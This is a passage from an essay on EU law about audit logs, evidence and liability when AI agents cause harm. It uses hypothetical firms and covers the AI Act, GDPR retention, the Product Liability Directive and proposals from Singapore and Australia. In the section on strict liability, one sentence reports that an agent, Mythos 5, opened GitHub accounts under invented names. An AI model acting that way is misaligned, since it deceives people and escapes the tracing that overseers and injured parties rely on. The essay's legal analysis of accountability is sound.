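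C's best option is probably to sue A under national law and ask the court to order disclosure. Disclosure rules differ widely between member states, and no court can order a company to produce a log that no longer exists. C should therefore write to both A and B on 1 November and ask them to preserve what they have. B's record of its reply may be the most important evidence, because it would show whether the reply contained the mistake or A's agent misread a correct one. But C has no contract with B and may not know that B was involved.

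The AI Act would not have helped the people in the earlier cases much either. Cars fall under separate vehicle laws, which are due to include comparable requirements later, and the July amendments moved machinery to a similar arrangement.

### Protection against tampering

Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work, which may protect a log from hackers but does not protect it from the company that owns it. The ban in Article 73 concerns altering the AI system after a serious incident and binds only the provider.

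A company could therefore keep its log in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit, and still comply with Article 12 as written. The draft standard has a clause on log protection, so the final version may require more. Even then, the standard will be voluntary, and a provider can try to show compliance another way.

The omission is surprising because hashes and signatures add little time to each action. The Act could have required that later changes to the record be detectable without specifying how, even if its drafters wanted to avoid prescribing a technology that could become outdated.

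### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

An agent's log contains a lot of personal data. In the email case, it would include the customer's file, the home address and the name of the employee who approved the message. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete or anonymise it once they no longer need it. The AI Act leaves these duties in place and explicitly makes an exception to its six-month minimum for keeping logs where data-protection law provides otherwise.

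Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a fixed deadline for deleting logs, and the GDPR lets companies keep data they need to defend against legal claims. But the mere possibility of a lawsuit would justify keeping everything forever, so regulators are unlikely to accept it without more specific reasons. A cautious company may well delete a log at six months, because the AI Act no longer clearly requires it after that and keeping it arguably breaches the GDPR.

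The conflict is smaller than it looks because a company can treat parts of the log differently. It could keep the times, event types and hashes for several years and delete the contents much sooner. If it encrypts each entry's contents with a separate key, it can destroy that key to make the contents unreadable without breaking the hash chain. It should also stop deleting as soon as somebody complains.

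This would help firm C. Suppose A has deleted the text of B's reply but kept its hash, and B still has its own copy. An expert can hash B's copy and compare the two hashes. If they match, B's copy is what A's agent received, and C can prove where the mistake began. If B has deleted its copy too, C can establish only that a reply arrived. The hash can also raise a privacy problem when the text is short, such as an address, because anyone could hash every address in a town and look for a match. Engineers can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it, but both companies then have to keep that value.

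### When the manufacturer has to explain itself

European law also has a way to compensate people when nobody can fully reconstruct what happened. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

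Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court can take into account that the product keeps learning after sale.

Suppose that a woman buys an AI agent to manage her household. It cancels her heart medication, and she ends up in hospital. The agent's manufacturer holds the log. Under the directive, the case would go roughly like this:

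1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the pharmacy's cancellation notice and her hospital records.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and it has to protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
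4. If the manufacturer complies but the material is too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. In England, by contrast, a criminal court starts by presuming that the computer worked. The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to look harder for their data than Tesla did after the Key Largo crash, because they could lose the case if they don't produce it.

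The position is less clear if the manufacturer has already deleted the log. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a deleted log is no longer at its disposal. If the deletion was lawful, the third step probably does not apply, and the woman has to rely on the fourth. This could happen often, because the minimum period for keeping logs is six months and she has much longer to sue. She has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible, and generally must sue within ten years of the product going on the market.

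The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's recitals mention products that lack legally required logging, so the presumption could apply to a high-risk system whose provider did not build in the logging that Article 12 requires. The household agent is probably not high-risk, so this presumption would not help the woman.

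None of this would help firm C either, because only people can claim under the directive, not companies. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that the owner does not use purely for work, so it would not cover C's lost orders. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, importers and sellers, so a company like A, which only uses an agent, is usually not liable under it.

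### The withdrawn directive

In September 2022, the Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to preserve and disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases, the court would also have presumed that the breach led to what the system did. Both people and companies could have brought claims, including against deployers.

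The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. The withdrawal made only a limited difference to C, because the disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems and C would still have had to prove that A was at fault. The person wrongly reported as bankrupt lost more, because under the proposal a court could have ordered A to hand over its logs, if A still had them.

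### Paying without tracing fault

Strict liability is the obvious counterexample to the claim by Nian and colleagues that accountability requires auditability. If the law made every deployer pay for any harm its agents cause, C would not need to know whether A's agent misread a reply or an employee gave it poor instructions. A's insurer could pay within weeks, and A would have a reason to be careful even if no court examined its conduct.

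In a hypothetical case, A's agent has a 3% chance each year of causing €1 million of harm. A better checking system would cut that chance to 1% and cost €10,000 a year. Under strict liability, the system reduces A's expected liability by €20,000 a year, which is more than it costs, so A buys it.

If only one injured party in three finds out that A's agent was responsible, the expected saving falls to about €6,700, and A is better off without the system. Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to trace the harm to a careless decision, but must still trace it to A. They may be unable to do so when an agent opens accounts under invented names, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub.

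Insurance can cover part of this gap. EU countries have bodies that compensate people hurt by unidentified drivers, and a similar fund for AI agents could have paid C without anyone identifying A. But it is easy to decide who should contribute to a fund for drivers because nearly all of them have to be insured, while there is no comparable register of companies that run agents. A fund that pays for untraceable harm also weakens each company's reason to prevent it, because careful and careless companies share the cost.

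Payment also does not solve every problem. The list of insolvent suppliers may contain other errors of the same kind, and A cannot find them without knowing how the first one happened. If both A and B are liable, a court may let C collect the whole sum from either, but the two firms or their insurers then have to divide it, which raises the question of who did what again. Insurers also need records of past failures to set sensible premiums. The convicted subpostmasters needed their names cleared, which money could not do.

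The claim is therefore too strong for compensation, which may need only a link from the harm to a company that can pay. It holds for explaining a failure, preventing the next one and clearing the innocent. A sensible law would combine strict liability, so that injured people do not have to wait for a full reconstruction, with a duty to keep records, so that a reconstruction is still possible.

### Proposals from Singapore and Australia

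Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) support record-keeping in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability one of ten principles. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls and results, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Deployers should make the logs tamper-evident.

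This goes well beyond Article 12 and applies to agents in general, but it is not binding, and it is optimistic about the law. Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on tamper-evident audit trails and cite Article 12 as an example, although the article does not mention tampering. When a task crosses organisations, they make whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That works if one company runs the whole process, but A and B only exchange a request and a reply, with no such layer between them.

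By contrast, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable when AI agents carry out tasks for which those people or companies would otherwise be responsible. The recommendation is in the committee's final report on AI, tabled on 24 November 2026, as summarised in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026). Under such a rule, A could not avoid liability by arguing that its agent made the decision, but C would still have to find out that A's agent was involved.

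Neely, who advises companies, concludes that the quality of a company's records then becomes its own problem. He would keep a chat log for an agent that books meetings, and a proper record of authority and actions for one that spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers. This is a better test for deciding which agents need an audit trail than the EU's list of fields, because it depends on what an agent can do to other people. To cover firm C, it would also have to include agents that can edit shared lists, since the most damaging thing A's agent did was edit one.
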